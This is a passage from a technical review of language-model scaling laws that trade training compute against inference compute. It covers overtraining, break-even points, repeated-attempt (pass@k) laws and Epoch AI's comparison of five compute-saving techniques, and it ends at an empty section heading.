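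They also calculated the trade-off in dollars, dividing each FLOP count by the chip's utilization and multiplying it by the price of chip time. This version assumes 50% utilization for training and for reading prompts, but only 1% for writing answers. It also assumes that each request has 70 input tokens and 215 output tokens, and it uses 2023 rental prices for Nvidia's A100 chips.

| Lifetime tokens | Chinchilla-style model | Least compute | Compute saved | Least money | Money saved |
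|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 1B on 27 billion | 0.63B on 47 billion | 9% | 0.33B on 152 billion | 50% |
| 200 billion | 7B on 276 billion | 5.4B on 367 billion | 3% | 2.9B on 929 billion | 34% |
| 1 trillion | 13B on 577 billion | 8.3B on 967 billion | 9% | 4.3B on 3.1 trillion | 49% |
| 5 trillion | 30B on 1.56 trillion | 16.4B on 3.27 trillion | 16% | 8.6B on 12.1 trillion | 58% |
| 10 trillion | 70B on 4.26 trillion | 41.6B on 7.92 trillion | 12% | 21.5B on 27 trillion | 54% |

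(The Chinchilla-style models have 27 to 61 tokens per parameter, not 20, because the calculation uses the original constants.)

The share of compute saved depends on the ratio of lifetime tokens to training tokens. The saving is smaller for the 70B model at 10 trillion lifetime tokens than for the 30B model at 5 trillion because the ratio is 2.3 for the 70B model and 3.2 for the 30B model. At 200 billion lifetime tokens, the 7B model serves fewer tokens than it trained on, so the Chinchilla rule is nearly right.

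The savings in money are far larger than the savings in compute because an operation takes about 25 times as much chip time when the model is writing an answer as it does in training. Utilization is 50 times lower when writing answers, but the calculation assumes 8-bit arithmetic for inference, which the chips can do twice as fast. A Chinchilla-style 70B model that serves 2 trillion tokens uses 1.3% more compute than the most compute-efficient model of equal quality, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest one. The assumed 1% utilization for inference is low for a busy service with large batches, so these savings are probably near the upper end.

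### Halving the example model

With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, halving the 10-billion-parameter example model raises the size term of the loss from 0.160 to 0.204. To keep the loss the same, the data term has to fall from 0.153 to 0.109, which takes 501 billion training tokens instead of 200 billion.

Training the smaller model takes 1.50 × 10²² FLOP instead of 1.20 × 10²², or 25% more. Each served token takes 10¹⁰ FLOP less. In general, replacing a model with N₁ parameters and D₁ tokens by a smaller one with N₂ and D₂ pays off after

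3 × (N₂D₂ − N₁D₁) / (N₁ − N₂)

served tokens, which here is 303 billion. At two billion tokens a day, that takes five months.

At that point the 5-billion-parameter model is a better choice than the original, but an intermediate size would be better than both. The next table gives the demand at which each size becomes the best choice.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Extra training compute | Beats the 10B model after | Best size at about | Saving over the 10B model there |
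|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 billion | 275 billion | 3% | 76 billion tokens | 195 billion tokens | 4% |
| 5 billion | 501 billion | 25% | 303 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24% |
| 4 billion | 782 billion | 56% | 565 billion | 2.9 trillion | 40% |
| 3 billion | 1.7 trillion | 157% | 1.3 trillion | 12 trillion | 59% |

The smaller model breaks even sooner when costs are measured in money instead of FLOPs. If training runs at 40% utilization and inference at 10% on the same chips, each inference FLOP costs four times as much as a training FLOP, and the 5-billion-parameter model breaks even after 76 billion tokens. Breaking even takes more tokens when answers are long, because much of the cost then comes from reading the KV cache, which shrinks by less than half when the parameter count halves.

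### Training far past the usual ratio

These calculations rely on a formula that researchers fitted mostly to models trained on fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, but the cheapest models in the dollar version are trained on 320 to 1,400. To test whether such long training still helps, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

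Loss kept falling throughout, and scores on a broad collection of tests rose as it fell. But the evidence for ratios above 1,000 tokens per parameter comes from one very small model, with 150 million parameters. The 2.5-billion-parameter model stopped at 500 tokens per parameter, and the 6-billion-parameter model had a single run at 20.

When the team fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it also overestimated how much training on more text would help. None of the fits matched the longest runs of the smallest model well. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025) similarly found in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* that leaving overtrained models out of the fit made predictions much worse for both the Chinchilla formula and their own. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) makes the same point in its title.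 A better formula also helps. The one from Videau and colleagues, which lets model size and data interact, more than halved the error in predicting runs on more text than the fit had included.

The break-even point is therefore uncertain too. With the constants that Sardana and colleagues fitted to all their runs, halving the size of the example model would take 78% more training compute instead of 25%, and would break even after about 940 billion tokens instead of 303 billion. Those constants are printed to two decimal places, and rounding in the data exponent alone could put the break-even point anywhere from 640 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens. Because the 300 billion estimate could be several times too low, a developer should fit the formula to models trained on its own data.

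### The smallest workable size

However much a model will be used, shrinking it eventually stops being worthwhile. De Vries (2023), in *Go smol or go home*, calculated how much extra training compute a smaller model needs to match a Chinchilla-optimal one, and found that for a given proportional reduction in size, the percentage increase is the same at every compute budget. De Vries used the original constants, and the last column shows the results with the corrected ones.

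| Share of the optimal size | Extra training compute, original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 100% | 157% |
| 25% | 188% | about 335% |

The blog Educating Silicon also recalculated the curve and found that small models need more compute than de Vries estimated. De Vries put the "critical model size" at around 30% of the optimal size and described it as a region of diminishing returns, not a hard threshold. The formula's limit is lower, at about 1.45 billion parameters for the example model.

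Sardana and colleagues saw no plateau in their runs and concluded that they had no evidence for a critical size. Their result is still compatible with one, because a small model's loss can keep falling throughout training and still approach a level above the larger model's loss. A direct test would take the loss of a Chinchilla-optimal model as a target and train smaller and smaller models until one failed to reach it on any practical amount of text.

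### Running out of text

Sardana and colleagues assume that the developer has as much text as it wants. The 3-billion-parameter version of the example needs almost nine times as much text as the original, and the largest case in the dollar version needs 27 trillion tokens. A developer with less text than that has to repeat some of it during training.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a loss formula for this situation that counts unique tokens separately from total tokens seen. Repeating text reduces the penalty for too little training but not a separate penalty for overfitting, c·N^γ/(unique tokens)^δ, which grows with model size N. Small models should therefore tolerate repetition better than large ones, which partly offsets their need for more text. The evidence includes tests on simple children's stories, with up to about 5,000 passes over the same text, so the formula's constants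 may not carry over to ordinary training data.

### Guessing the demand

The law also requires a forecast of T, which is why Bian, Yan and Venkataraman call the law impractical. Such forecasts can be badly wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, demand after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably far exceeded what providers had expected.

A rough forecast can still be enough, because errors in one direction waste more compute than errors in the other. The table gives total compute for three versions of the example model, in units of 10²² FLOP.

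| Lifetime tokens | 10 billion parameters | 5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 1 trillion | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 10 trillion | 21.2 | 11.5 | 9.1 |

The 5-billion-parameter model never uses more than 27% more compute than the best of the three, even though demand varies a hundredfold. The 10-billion-parameter model uses more than twice as much compute as necessary if the product succeeds, as does the 3-billion-parameter model if the product fails. Moderate overtraining therefore protects against uncertain demand while adding fairly little compute.

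Demand may also depend on the model itself. Sardana and colleagues assume equal demand for two models of equal quality, but note that the smaller one may get more requests because it responds faster. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) lets demand vary with the model's error, though only for a model with a single parameter.

### Harder fine-tuning

After the main training run, developers fine-tune most models to follow instructions and often quantize them as well. Low loss from the main run matters only if it survives these steps. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this on overtrained models in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took snapshots from the training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one on instructions.

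Before fine-tuning, more training always improved the model. After fine-tuning, the snapshot trained on 3 trillion tokens scored 2% to 3% lower than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about the same as one trained on 1.5 trillion. The decline began at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter.

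To find the cause, the team trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time, then added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Each additional training token improves a model less than the one before, so at some point the added fragility outweighs the improvement. Fine-tuning in smaller steps reduces the damage but can leave the model worse at the new task.

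Later work suggests that the fragility comes partly from the way developers usually shrink the updates towards the end of training, which lowers the loss. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) found that this leaves the model in a "sharp" region, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss steeply. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a training method that steers the model towards flatter regions. A 1-billion-parameter model was trained with this method for 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary training. Compared with a model trained by the standard recipe, it lost 31% less of its earlier ability when fine-tuned on mathematics, and 40% less when quantized to 4 bits. The method roughly doubles the compute per training step, but it was used for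 little more than 1% of the tokens.

Overtraining can therefore do harm that the loss formula doesn't account for, but the studies found this harm at extreme ratios of tokens to parameters and in small models, and a modest change to training reduces it. The 5-billion-parameter model in the example is trained on 100 tokens per parameter, far below the range where OLMo-1B declined. Some of the cheapest models in the dollar version are much closer to that range, and that calculation also assumes that quantizing to 8 bits does no harm.

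### Shape and latency

For a given number of tokens, the term 2NT is the same for all models of one size, but Bian, Yan and Venkataraman found that the latency of such models could differ by a factor of up to 3.5. A chip can do much of the work within a layer in parallel, but it has to finish each layer before starting the next, so latency grows in proportion to the number of layers. A wide model with few layers is therefore faster than a narrow model of the same size with many layers.

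They replaced the forecast of lifetime tokens with three limits that a developer knows in advance: the largest model that fits on the device, the amount of training text and the longest acceptable delay. They then added shape to the loss formula:

L = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) × (1 + ε·R^γ)

R is the model's width divided by its number of layers, and ε and γ are fitted constants. After training 63 models, the team used the formula to design Morph-1B, which has 12 layers instead of the usual 24 and is one and a half times as wide. It answered in 1.96 seconds, while a model of standard shape trained on the same text took 3.61 seconds and had the same average accuracy. The team timed one request at a time, so the result applies better to a personal device than to a data centre that serves large batches.

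In *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025), Bian, Yu and colleagues object that removing layers can make a model generalize worse after fine-tuning. They kept the number of layers fixed and varied the width, the share of parameters used for attention, and how many attention heads share one set of keys and values, since sharing shrinks the KV cache. After training more than 200 models, they arrived at a 3-billion-parameter design that generated up to 42% more tokens per second than Meta's Llama 3.2 3B design, with slightly lower loss on the same training text.

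A faster design weakens the case for overtraining. If both versions of the example model generated 42% more tokens in the same chip time, the smaller one would save less chip time per token, and its break-even point would rise from 303 billion tokens to about 430 billion.

Mixture-of-experts models can reduce inference compute further, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) used more than 280 training runs to fit a law that covers both these and ordinary models. Among models with 1.1 billion total parameters and the same training compute, those with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the ordinary model while using 36% and 61% less compute per token at inference. Each token also took less compute in training, so the mixture-of-experts models trained on more text. As a rule of thumb, the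 team suggests that a model with *n* experts, up to eight, will beat a Chinchilla-optimal model of the same total size if it trains on *n* times as much text.

The best size for a model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can read and write, also depends on expected use. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) adds up training and inference costs for different vocabulary sizes. The best size for inference varied by a factor of 16 across batch sizes from 1 to 4,096.

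### One answer per query, at fixed quality

All these laws assume that a smaller model with the same loss answers each query once and uses as many tokens as the larger one. If the 5-billion-parameter model needed 50% more tokens per answer to do equally well, its saving per query would halve, and it would break even only after answering queries that would have taken the original model 606 billion tokens. If it needed twice as many tokens, it would never break even. Roberts and colleagues drop the single-answer assumption by adding the number of attempts to the law.

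Sardana and colleagues also hold quality fixed, as measured by loss. Their law shows how to reach a chosen loss with the least compute, but not which loss to aim for. Ludziejewski and colleagues instead fix the total budget for training and inference and look for the lowest loss. A developer can use this to estimate how good a model the budget allows, but not whether users would value the improvement. De Vries pointed out that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability. A small model trained on more text tends to be weaker at recalling facts than a larger one with the same loss, so a developer should compare the two on the product's own tasks before treating the smaller one as a substitute.

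## Scaling laws that count repeated attempts

A smaller model is less likely to get a question right on any one attempt, but it can make more attempts with the same compute. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts and colleagues added this choice to the Chinchilla rule. They fix one budget for training and another for inference, then look for the model size N, training tokens D and number of attempts k that give the best result within both:

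6ND ≤ training budget

2Nk ≤ inference budget C

Using the whole inference budget gives k = C/(2N). C is the compute per token of the answer, summed over all attempts, so the rule assumes every attempt is equally long. The table shows what is possible with 140 billion FLOP per token.

| Parameters | Attempts |
|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1 |
| 10 billion | 7 |
| 7 billion | 10 |
| 1 billion | 70 |

### A loss law with a term for attempts

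Roberts and colleagues built two models of how the result depends on N, D and k. The simpler one adds a term to the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The loss here is the negative logarithm of pass@k, calculated for each question and then averaged. With a single attempt, it is the ordinary loss on the correct answer, and G is part of the constant.

If both budgets are fixed, making the model 1% larger leaves about 1% fewer training tokens and 1% fewer attempts. At the best size, the gain from the extra parameters equals the sum of the two losses:

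α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β + γ·G/k^γ

The last term, which the Chinchilla condition lacks, always lowers the best model size. For example, suppose we use the corrected Chinchilla constants, the training budget of the 10-billion-parameter example, an inference budget of 140 billion FLOP per token, and invented values of 0.3 for G and 0.5 for γ. The best model then has about 4 billion parameters, trains on 500 billion tokens and makes 17 attempts. The ratio of training tokens to parameters rises from 20 to about 125.

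The formula can hold only over a limited range of k. If a model has any chance of answering each question, unlimited attempts bring the true loss to zero, but the formula levels off at E plus the penalties for size and data. In the formula, going from one attempt to ten also lowers the loss equally for a weak model and a strong one, whereas in Levi's theory better training makes later attempts more useful.

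### Why unequal difficulty matters

The second model predicts pass@k directly. Calculating pass@k from the average chance of success per attempt, p, would overestimate it, because questions differ in difficulty.

Roberts and colleagues therefore let p vary between questions according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape. The average of p is a/(a + b), and for a given average, a smaller sum a + b means a wider spread. Averaged over all questions,

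pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k)/B(a, b)

where B is a standard mathematical function, the beta function. For a whole number of attempts, the fraction is a product of k simpler ones:

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × (b + 2)/(a + b + 2) × …

Each factor is the chance that an attempt fails after all the earlier ones failed. The factors grow because every failure is evidence that the question is hard. With a = 0.2 and b = 1.8, the first attempt fails 90% of the time, but a tenth attempt after nine failures fails 98% of the time.

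In the next table, the average chance per attempt is always 10%.

| Attempts | Equal difficulty | Some spread (a = 2, b = 18) | Wide spread (a = 0.2, b = 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 58% | 34% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 98% | 57% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 73% |

With the wide spread, the model has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering correctly per attempt on about 29% of the questions. When k, the number of attempts, is large, the failure rate falls as k^(−a), so a corresponds to the exponent h in Levi's theory.

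To connect this to training, the team estimates a model's loss from N and D with the Chinchilla formula. The average of p is an S-shaped function of that loss, and a + b is an exponential function of it. Training can therefore change both the average difficulty of the questions and how much their difficulty varies.

### Tests on small models

Roberts and colleagues fitted both models to 106 checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They took 85 from an earlier scaling study and trained the other 21 themselves, on far more text per parameter. Four of the eight tasks were existing benchmarks: LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and the science tests ARC-Easy, SciQ and OpenBookQA. The team used GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to generate the other four, which were sets of 1,000 short completions on facts, arithmetic, everyday causes and spatial relations.

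At every training budget, the best model was smaller and more overtrained than the Chinchilla rule prescribes. The Beta model put the optimum at even more overtraining than the loss law did. When model size followed the Chinchilla rule, raising the training budget sometimes made results worse, because the larger model could make fewer attempts with the same inference compute.

The team then fitted both models to the 85 older checkpoints alone and predicted the results of the new, overtrained ones. The average error was 2.8% for the loss law and 8.4% for the Beta model, and both predicted somewhat better results than the new checkpoints achieved. The errors aren't strictly comparable because the models predict different quantities, but both are small for predictions outside the fitted range.

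The last test compared actual checkpoints with equal training compute (2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) and an inference budget of 2 billion FLOP per token. The numbers of attempts in the table are calculated as k = C/(2N), so they can be fractions.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Solved (%) | Chinchilla-optimal model | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 37M, 27 attempts | 49.9 | 455M, 2.2 attempts | 27.3 |
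| Arithmetic | 37M, 27 attempts | 57.9 | 901M, 1.1 attempts | 18.4 |
| Simple facts | 84M, 12 attempts | 14.6 | 901M, 1.1 attempts | 5.8 |
| SciQ | 37M, 27 attempts | 1.2 | 611M, 1.6 attempts | 0.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 149M, 6.7 attempts | 0.14 | 611M, 1.6 attempts | 0.07 |

The overtrained 37-million-parameter model beat the 455-million-parameter model on all eight tasks. By the 6ND rule, the smaller model trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, and the larger one on about 9 billion, or 21 per parameter. Since the two models had the same training and inference budgets, the result doesn't depend on how many queries the model will serve, unlike the results of Snell and Sardana.

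The scores are near zero because the team measured success by the probability that a model assigns to the exact text of the correct answer, even on tests that normally offer four options. Both models almost always fail on ARC-Easy, so a twofold lead there is weak evidence about useful systems.

Fine-tuning raised these scores and left the ranking unchanged on the three science tests. When the training signal came only from the answers, an 84-million-parameter model reached 66.8% on SciQ, while the best conventional model, with 347 million parameters, reached 57.6%. After fine-tuning, the best models were also slightly closer to the Chinchilla ratio, which is consistent with Springer's finding that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

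### Picking the right attempt

Pass@k assumes a perfect checker, but none exists for LAMBADA because a program given 27 guesses at the last word of a passage can't determine which one the author wrote. Emadi (2026) makes this objection in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, a review of the evidence for shifting compute between training and inference. According to Emadi, the experiments support overtraining for pass@k under a simplified compute count, but leave out the compute needed to reliably select a correct answer.

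For a single question, the accuracy of the answer that a user receives is

accuracy = pass@k × r

where r is the chance that the system picks a correct attempt when there is one. In Emadi's worked example, each attempt is right 20% of the time and costs one unit, and the budget is 12 units. A cheap selector with an r of 65% leaves enough for ten attempts and returns a correct answer 58% of the time. A better one, with an r of 95%, costs eight times as much per attempt and leaves enough for only six, yet it returns a correct answer 70% of the time. The cheap selector could never exceed 65%, however many attempts it had to choose from.

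The same arithmetic shows how accurate a selector the small models would need. To match the larger model's 27.3% on LAMBADA, the 37-million-parameter model would need a selector that picks the right word in 55% of the cases where the model produced it. On SciQ after fine-tuning, the figure is 86%. These are averages over many questions, and the larger models would need some selection too. A selector also uses compute, which 2Nk does not include.

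In VentureBeat's *Train-to-Test scaling explained*, Roberts said the method suits reasoning-heavy uses such as coding and would probably help less with knowledge-heavy ones such as chat. Code often comes with tests that can serve as a checker, but none of the eight tasks involves code.

### Forecasting pass@k from training compute

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied a related question: how well can developers predict an expensive model's pass@k from cheaper models? They drew actual samples, up to 10,000 attempts per problem, from Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters at various stages of training. The models attempted 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. For each k, the team fitted

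−log(pass@k) = E₀ + K/(training compute)^α

On GSM8K, α rose from 0.121 with one attempt to 0.375 with 10,000. A tenfold increase in training compute therefore cut the second term by 24% with one attempt and by 58% with 10,000. On MATH, α reached 0.58 with 10,000 attempts, so the same increase cut the term by 74%.

Training and repeated attempts therefore seem to reinforce each other, which the loss law of Roberts and colleagues doesn't allow. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Schaeffer and colleagues average pass@k over the questions before taking the logarithm, while Roberts and colleagues take the logarithm before averaging. Emadi points out that two resources can appear to reinforce each other on one scale and weaken each other on another, even when both scales rank all systems in the same order.

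The constant E₀ is the part of the error that more training can't remove. On GSM8K it fell to zero by about 100 attempts, but on MATH it was still 0.45 at 10,000 attempts, which would cap the share of problems solved at 64%. Qwen2.5-72B scored 83.8% on MATH with a single answer, so the cap is specific to Pythia and its training data.

To test their forecasts, the researchers withheld the largest model and predicted its results from models that used less compute. With 1 or 100 attempts, the forecasts were reliable only if some of those models were within about two orders of magnitude of the largest model's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the limit was about 1.5 orders of magnitude. A second formula used the probability that a model assigns to a worked solution. Its constants stayed stable over about five orders of magnitude on GSM8K, but only two on MATH. Overall, its forecasts were about as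 accurate as the first formula's.

These limits matter for Roberts and colleagues' largest claims. Their charts extend to 10²⁵ FLOP of training, about 390,000 times the compute of their largest runs. The direction of the effect is plausible at that scale, since smaller models will still get more attempts, but the exact ratio of tokens to parameters is very uncertain.

### What overtraining costs when attempts are fixed

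Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated how much training compute a developer wastes by choosing the wrong model size. They hold k fixed, so a smaller model gets no extra attempts, and overtraining always reduces performance. If r is the model's size divided by the best size for its training budget, the part of the error that training can reduce grows by a factor of

Φ = [γ·r^(−β) + β·r^γ] / (β + γ)

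where β and γ are now the exponents for size and data in a formula for pass@k. The model then performs as well as a model of the best size trained with Φ^(−1/α) times as much compute.

Suppose β and γ are equal. With α at 0.375, both are 0.75. A model half the best size then performs as if it had 71% of its training compute, and a model a tenth of the best size performs as if it had 6%. Under the rule k = C/(2N), the first gets twice as many attempts as a model of the best size, and the second gets ten times as many. Overtraining is worthwhile if the extra attempts make up for the lost training, which becomes harder as the model shrinks.

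### When longer training makes answers less varied

Repeated attempts help only if the answers differ. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving any question on each attempt, while another always solves 60% of the questions and always fails the rest. The second is better with one attempt, but with ten attempts the first solves about 99.9% of the questions and the second still solves 60%.

Further training can push a model towards the second pattern. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that longer training with the standard loss can lower the share of problems solved in N attempts, and that limiting the model's confidence improves mathematical reasoning. A listener raised a similar concern at a talk by Roberts, which the data company Snorkel AI published as *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026). Roberts replied that every checkpoint had received the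 same fine-tuning, and that the law doesn't cover how much compute to spend on fine-tuning.

The overtrained checkpoints still performed better with up to 27 attempts, so any loss of variety was too small to cancel the benefit. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train reasoning models.

### Evidence from a larger model

The experiments covered only short answers and models with fewer than a billion parameters. Leaving out memory costs would matter more with long chains of thought, because the *Kinetics* cost model favours larger models once it includes the KV cache.

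In the Snorkel AI talk, Roberts cited a much longer training run as a sign that industry practice matches the forecasts. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M*, released in March 2026, has 350 million parameters and trained on 28 trillion tokens, or 80,000 per parameter. That took about 5.9 × 10²² FLOP, enough to train a 22-billion-parameter model on 440 billion tokens under the Chinchilla rule. Roberts said the model lies near the trend the laws predict.

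This is weak evidence that such a ratio is best for repeated attempts. Liquid AI designed the model to run fast on phones and other small devices, and advises against using it for mathematics or code, where automatic checks are most common. An earlier version trained on 10 trillion tokens scored 19.3% on MMLU-Pro and 18.2% on IFBench, a test of following instructions, while the newer version scored 20.0% and 40.7%. The newer version also had large-scale reinforcement learning, so the extra text may not explain the larger gain. A direct test would compare this model with a 22-billion-parameter one at the same inference budget, on tasks with an exact checker.

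Extreme overtraining may also exhaust the supply of training data, as Roberts acknowledged to VentureBeat.

### From two budgets to an exchange rate

Because Roberts and colleagues fix the training and inference budgets separately, their results show how to use each budget but not whether to move compute from one to the other. Their loss law does contain the information needed to calculate an exchange rate. At the best model size, reducing training compute by 1% raises the loss by about 1% of β·B/D^β, and increasing inference compute by 1% lowers it by about 1% of γ·G/k^γ. The slope of the equal-performance curve is therefore −s, with

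s = (β·B/D^β) / (γ·G/k^γ)

In the illustration with invented values for G and γ, s is about 1.1, so offsetting a 1% cut in training compute takes about 1.1% more inference compute. This rate rises as attempts increase, because each further attempt helps less, and falls as training data increases.

A developer choosing the two budgets would also need to know how many queries the model will serve, since the inference budget applies to each one. At the talk, a listener suggested setting N, D and k so that an extra unit of compute brings the same benefit whether it is spent on N, D or k. Roberts said the team had not explored this.

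The existing checkpoints would be enough for a first measurement. They cover 12 training budgets, and researchers could calculate pass@k for any number of attempts from the probabilities the checkpoints assign to correct answers. They could then find, for each training budget, the smallest inference budget that reaches a given score, as Jones did for Hex, and check whether the resulting curve is straight.

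## Estimates that compare many techniques

Each scaling law covers one or two techniques, but a developer can choose among many, from pruning to longer reasoning. Researchers have compared them in two ways. One is to draw an equal-performance curve for each technique and measure how far a developer can move along it before saving more of one kind of compute takes too much of the other. The other is to estimate how much extra training would have improved the model as much as the technique did.

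### Five techniques on a common scale

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) took the first approach in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, a report for Epoch AI. They studied five techniques: changing model size relative to data, tree search, pruning, repeated sampling and chain of thought. Where they could, they worked out how performance depends on both kinds of compute, fixed a level of performance, and plotted the combinations of training and inference compute that reach it on logarithmic axes. They called the useful part of each curve the span of efficient exchange, where saving 1% of one kind of compute takes less than 6% more of the other.

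The Chinchilla formula shows how this works for model size and data. If the loss stays the same, making a model 1% smaller raises its training compute by about

(α·A/N^α) / (β·B/D^β) − 1 per cent

For a Chinchilla-optimal model this expression is zero, so the first small cuts in size require almost no extra training compute. The span starts where the expression equals 1/6 and ends where it equals 6. With the original Chinchilla constants, training compute rises by 1.2 orders of magnitude over this span and inference compute falls by 0.7, which matches the figures that Villalobos and Atkinson give. The limit of 6 to 1 is a choice, and a limit of 3 to 1 would shrink the changes to 0.6 orders of magnitude for training and 0.5 for inference.

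The table gives the largest spans they found, in orders of magnitude, as Epoch AI reproduced them in its 2024 essay on allocating compute.

| Technique | Training | Inference | Effect of larger scale | Models in 2023 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size against data | 1.2 | 0.7 | None | Minimal training |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | Falls to zero near perfect performance | Mixed |
| Pruning | About 1 | About 1 | Grows slightly | Minimal training |
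| Repeated sampling, costly checking | 1 | 1.45 | None | Minimal inference |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | Grows | Minimal inference |
| Chain of thought | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown | Minimal inference |

The two figures for tree search are separate maximums. According to an AI-generated abstract of the report, 1.6 orders of magnitude of inference compute replace one of training compute when the program plays badly, and one of inference replaces 1.6 of training when it plays well. Jones's lines for Hex have a constant rate between these two, with 15 times as much inference compute replacing 10 times as much training compute.

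When checking answers takes a lot of resources, offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 28 times as much inference compute. This estimate draws on AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for competitive programming. Inference can replace much more training compute only where a computer can test answers with few resources and failed attempts do no harm. Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to meet these conditions, and named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

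Even there, the far end of the span suits only questions that are asked rarely. At that end, a model uses a thousandth of the training compute and a million times the inference compute. The 10-billion-parameter example model would use 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per 1,000-token answer, and after about 600 questions the extra inference compute would cancel the saving in training compute.

Villalobos and Atkinson did not estimate a trade-off for chain of thought because in 2023 a model either used it or didn't, and two points are too few to fit a curve. The evidence for the other rows is also limited, since a whole row can be based on a single model family or system. The estimated effects of scale are even less certain. For sampling when answers take little compute to check, the estimated span of the trade-off grows by 0.75 orders of magnitude in both training and inference compute for every tenfold increase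 in training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson warn that some of their results extrapolate over many orders of magnitude and should be treated with skepticism.

### Two figures for overtraining

The report's overview says that a developer could match Chinchilla's performance by using two orders of magnitude more training compute to save one order of magnitude of inference compute. This seems to conflict with the table, where the span ends at 1.2 orders of magnitude of extra training compute and 0.7 of inference savings. Going from there to 2 and 1 would take 0.8 more of training to save 0.3 more of inference, a rate below 3 to 1, so the span should not have ended at 1.2.

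Following the curve from Chinchilla-optimal size, with the original constants, removes most of the conflict.

| Part of the curve | Extra training (orders of magnitude) | Inference saved |
|---|---|---|
| Before the span | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| The span | 1.21 | 0.71 |
| Beyond the span | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Total | 2.00 | 0.90 |

The overview's example appears to cover all three parts and to round 0.9 up to 1. This rounding makes a large difference, because by the same formula, saving a full order of magnitude of inference compute would take nearly five orders of magnitude of extra training compute.

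With the corrected constants, the span is about 1.0 orders of magnitude in training compute and 0.6 in inference compute. A hundredfold increase in training compute makes the model only about six times smaller, so overtraining is a somewhat weaker substitute for inference compute than it appears in the 2023 table.

### The rule of thumb

Villalobos and Atkinson generalized from these cases that each technique can reduce either training or inference compute by about one order of magnitude while increasing the other by somewhat more than one.

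Later authors have read the rule in different ways. Epoch AI dropped the "somewhat more than" and used a one-for-one rate to derive a rule for dividing spending between training and inference. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) also uses a one-for-one rate, so that doubling training compute halves the inference compute needed. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord interprets the results of both Jones and the Villalobos and Atkinson report to mean that 1,000 times more inference compute matches 100 times more training compute. For the same increase in training, the rate for sampling with costly checking gives about 800 times more inference, which is close to Ord's figure, but Jones's rate for Hex gives only 225 times more.

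The choice of rate matters little for small changes in training compute. Halving training compute requires twice as much inference compute at one rate and 2.7 times as much at the other. For a 100-fold cut, the two estimates differ by a factor of eight.

### Combining techniques

Five techniques that each save one order of magnitude of compute do not generally save five when combined. Villalobos and Atkinson found at least one pair whose combined effect equalled the sum of the separate effects, but considered it a special case. Techniques that work in the same way save less together than the sum of their separate savings. Overtraining and pruning both produce a model with fewer parameters, so once one has removed the parameters a model can spare, the other has little left to remove. Overtraining and tree search combine well because overtraining reduces the compute needed for each pass through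 the network, while tree search uses more passes.

Few pairs of techniques are unrelated in this way, so Villalobos and Atkinson put the limit for combinations at two to three orders of magnitude, or six or more when checking answers takes little compute. Chain of thought and tree search also help mainly on tasks that break down into steps, so there are fewer techniques to combine on other tasks.

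How much a developer can still gain depends on which techniques the model already uses. GPT-3, PaLM and Chinchilla, the large models of 2020 to 2022, were near the middle of the combined range because they didn't use pruning or overtraining to save inference compute, or spend more of it on search or long reasoning. Villalobos and Atkinson guessed that GPT-4 was nearer the low-inference end, because its developer had to serve so many users. They concluded that a company could use more inference compute to give a few users, or its own staff, a system equivalent to one trained with 100 times as much compute. Overtraining and long reasoning have since become routine, so today's models have already made some of the possible gains in both directions.

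### Compute-equivalent gain

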